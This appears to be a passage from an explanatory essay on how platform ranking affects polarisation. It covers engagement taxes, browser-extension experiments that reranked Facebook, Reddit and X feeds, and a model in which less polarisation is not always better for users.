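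A tax that rises with the time each user spends would change the stream. Suppose the owner keeps a share $e^{-0.5t}$ of what he earns from Carla in week $t$, which is 61 per cent after one week, 37 per cent after two and 14 per cent after four. This affects him exactly as a discount rate of 0.5 would, effectively making him less patient than Carla, so he stays silent for 2.8 weeks and then reveals everything. Her average wait falls from 4 weeks to 2.8, mainly because nobody has to wait for months. But half of all readers in her position would have had the answer sooner without the tax.

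Even that improvement depends on how delay hurts the reader. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, where each period of waiting harms her equally, the owner keeps her for the same average time however his revenue varies with that time, as long as an extra minute still earns him something. A rising tax in this model would make waits more equal but no shorter on average.

### Taxing likes and shares

Germano and colleagues propose an "engagement tax" on social interactions such as likes and shares. The tax is meant to give platforms a reason to lower $\eta$, the extra ranking weight on items that people have liked or shared.

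Unlike a flat tax, this one makes likes less profitable relative to the platform's other sources of revenue. In a hypothetical example, the platform earns 1 for every minute of reading and 2 for every like or share.

| | No extra weight on likes | Large extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of reading | 20 | 18 |
| Likes and shares | 2 | 5 |
| Revenue without a tax | 24 | 28 |
| Revenue after a flat 50% tax | 12 | 14 |
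| Revenue after a tax of 1.5 on each like or share | 21 | 20.5 |

The platform gives likes a large weight if there is no tax or a flat one, but stops doing so once the tax on each like exceeds about 1.33. If likes were its only source of income, however, a tax on them would amount to a flat tax.

Whether taxing likes helps depends on who does the liking. In Germano and colleagues' simulations, giving likes more weight in the ranking moved clicks away from the truth when people with extreme views shared the most, but towards it when everyone was equally willing to share. A tax on all likes could therefore improve political news and make restaurant reviews worse. A government could tax likes only on political posts, but it would then have to decide which posts are political.

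The tax also leaves personalisation in place, and personalisation adds to polarisation in the same model. A platform might respond by ranking posts on something the tax doesn't cover, such as how long people look at them. The closest thing to a real test is Facebook's 2018 update, which moved the weights in the opposite direction. For the reasons given earlier, it is weak evidence about what a tax would do.

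### Changing the ranking

Researchers have tested new rankings on real users by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders posts before the page shows them. They did not have to wait for a law or a company's permission.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test, which covered 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Each person was randomly assigned to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers. The table gives effects on affective polarisation, which the researchers measured by asking how warmly people felt towards each party and how comfortable they would be with friends from the other side.

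| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals sided with conservative views, or the reverse | Not significant |
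| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news on the user's own topics from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 |

The first, second and fourth are versions of bridging-based ranking. None of the five removed the platform's profile of the user. The extension worked on a feed that the platform had already personalised, and Add News matched its stories to each person's interests. The experiment therefore tests a different goal for the ranking while keeping personalisation.

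The combined effect of 0.027 standard deviations is small, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the rankings reversed roughly two and a half years of growth. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everybody would count as an improvement.

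The combined effect on polarisation could also be partly luck. It was one of ten main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, and it was significant only at the 5 per cent level. If none of the rankings had done anything, and the ten outcomes were independent, there would still have been a 40 per cent chance of at least one such result. But all five estimates pointed the same way, and a smaller experiment on X had already found an effect of similar size.

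*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes that experiment, which is the one on hostile political posts mentioned earlier. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as dislike of the other party, support for political violence and biased treatment of politicised facts. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days. Everyone's feed stayed the same for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

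People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that run from almost zero to more than 4 points. The first change to the feed removed about 91 per cent of the hostile posts people would have seen, while the second added only about 23 per cent. If the estimates are right, a small increase in hostile posts shifts feelings about as much as removing nearly all of them. But the extra posts were chosen to match the reader's own politics, which may have strengthened their effect.

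It is unclear whether a company would lose money by adopting such a ranking. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and think any effect would be small, but their figures don't rule out a large one. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46 per cent of what they saw, compared with 0.74 per cent in their control group. People who saw more reshared 1.07 per cent, compared with 0.52 per cent in their control group. Reshares were so rare that these differences could be due to chance, but losing more than a third of its reshares would matter to a company.

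The study by Stray and colleagues had more participants and ran longer. Their alternative rankings reduced active use of Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and of Reddit by about 12, but increased use of X by about 19. They conclude that X, at least, could have a less divisive feed without users spending less time on it, but one of the rankings, Diverse Approval, significantly reduced time on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, whereas most people scroll on their phones.

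Users reported a slightly worse experience on the platforms with the new feeds, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News was one of the two rankings that clearly reduced hostility. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic was the other, and it had no significant effect on users' experience, which makes it the more promising of the two.

All of these gains are in how people feel about one another. Stray and colleagues also tested knowledge of the news and found no significant effect for any ranking, including Add News. People may have learned the same things elsewhere, or scrolled past the extra stories. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth and emotions such as anger, but not what people knew. So if Ana and Ben used one of these feeds, they might dislike each other a little less, but there is no evidence that they would agree more about the speed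 limit or find out sooner whether it worked.

The effects could grow if a platform changed the ranking for everyone. People who see calmer posts may write calmer ones, and politicians and journalists may adapt to whatever the ranking rewards. Stray and colleagues expect this, but their experiment couldn't measure it because their participants were a tiny share of each platform's users.

### When less polarisation is a gain

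Everyone who tested these rankings treated lower polarisation as an improvement. Chitiva and Hernández (2026), in *Platform-Induced Coordination*, ask when it makes users better off. They study how far apart people's actions are, which is different from dislike and can differ from disagreement about facts.

In their model, each user has an ideal action, which depends on a fact and on her own tastes, but she also wants to act much as other people do. Driving is a good example, because a road is safer when everyone goes at a similar speed. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, be the weight that drivers put on matching one another. The model's formula for each user's payoff then implies that the average payoff is

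$$W=-(1-\alpha)M-2\alpha V$$

Here $M$ is the average squared distance between people's actions and the actions that would be ideal for them, and $V$ is the variance of their actions (with divisor $n-1$ for $n$ people), the paper's measure of polarisation. A regulator who reduces $V$ without increasing $M$ always makes users better off on average. This improvement is not guaranteed if bringing people's actions closer together also moves them further from what is ideal for each person.

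Suppose the ideal speed is 50 kilometres an hour for Ana and 56 for Ben. If each drives at their own ideal speed, $M$ is 0 and $V$ is 18. If both drive at 53, $V$ falls to 0 but $M$ rises to 9. Driving at the same speed is better for them only if $\alpha$ is above 0.2. For a private decision, such as what to have for lunch, $\alpha$ is close to 0, and making people's choices more alike only makes them worse off.

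The platform in the model chooses whose posts each user sees. A post contains evidence about the fact, the kind of person who wrote it, and how she is likely to act. Users reason correctly about one another but don't work out how the platform chose the posts they see. Chitiva and Hernández show that two natural ideas about such a platform are wrong.

Showing everyone everything isn't always best for users, because hiding the posts of a small minority with very different tastes can raise the total payoff. Those posts help others learn the fact, but they also pull readers towards people whose ideal action is far from their own. The harm from this pull can outweigh the value of the information when tastes matter a lot and the minority is small. This can't happen when $\alpha$ is close to 0, because people then have no reason to follow one another. The result also concerns only the total payoff,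 and a minority that a platform has silenced may reasonably object to being judged by that standard.

Polarisation, measured as the total spread of actions, can be higher when each group sees only the other group's posts than when each group is in an echo chamber. In an echo chamber, all members of a group see the same posts and act alike, so the only differences are between the groups. If each group sees only the other group's posts, its members no longer share their own posts with one another, and they begin to differ among themselves. A regulator who forced platforms to show people the other side could therefore increase polarisation by this measure.

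In the model, many different feeds produce the same total activity, so a platform that cares only about that total would accept whichever one a regulator picked. But a platform paid for attention cares about more than that total, so it might well resist the regulator's choice.

For the speed limit itself, the same formula shows that polarisation can be lower when drivers know less. Suppose the accident figures show that 50 is the ideal speed for both drivers, but neither has seen the figures and both drive at 60, so their polarisation is zero. If the app tells only Ana, she slows to 50 while Ben stays at 60, and polarisation rises to 50. Yet the two are better off on average as long as $\alpha$ is below one third, because Ana now drives at the right speed. If the app tells them both, they are better off still, whatever the value of $\alpha$.
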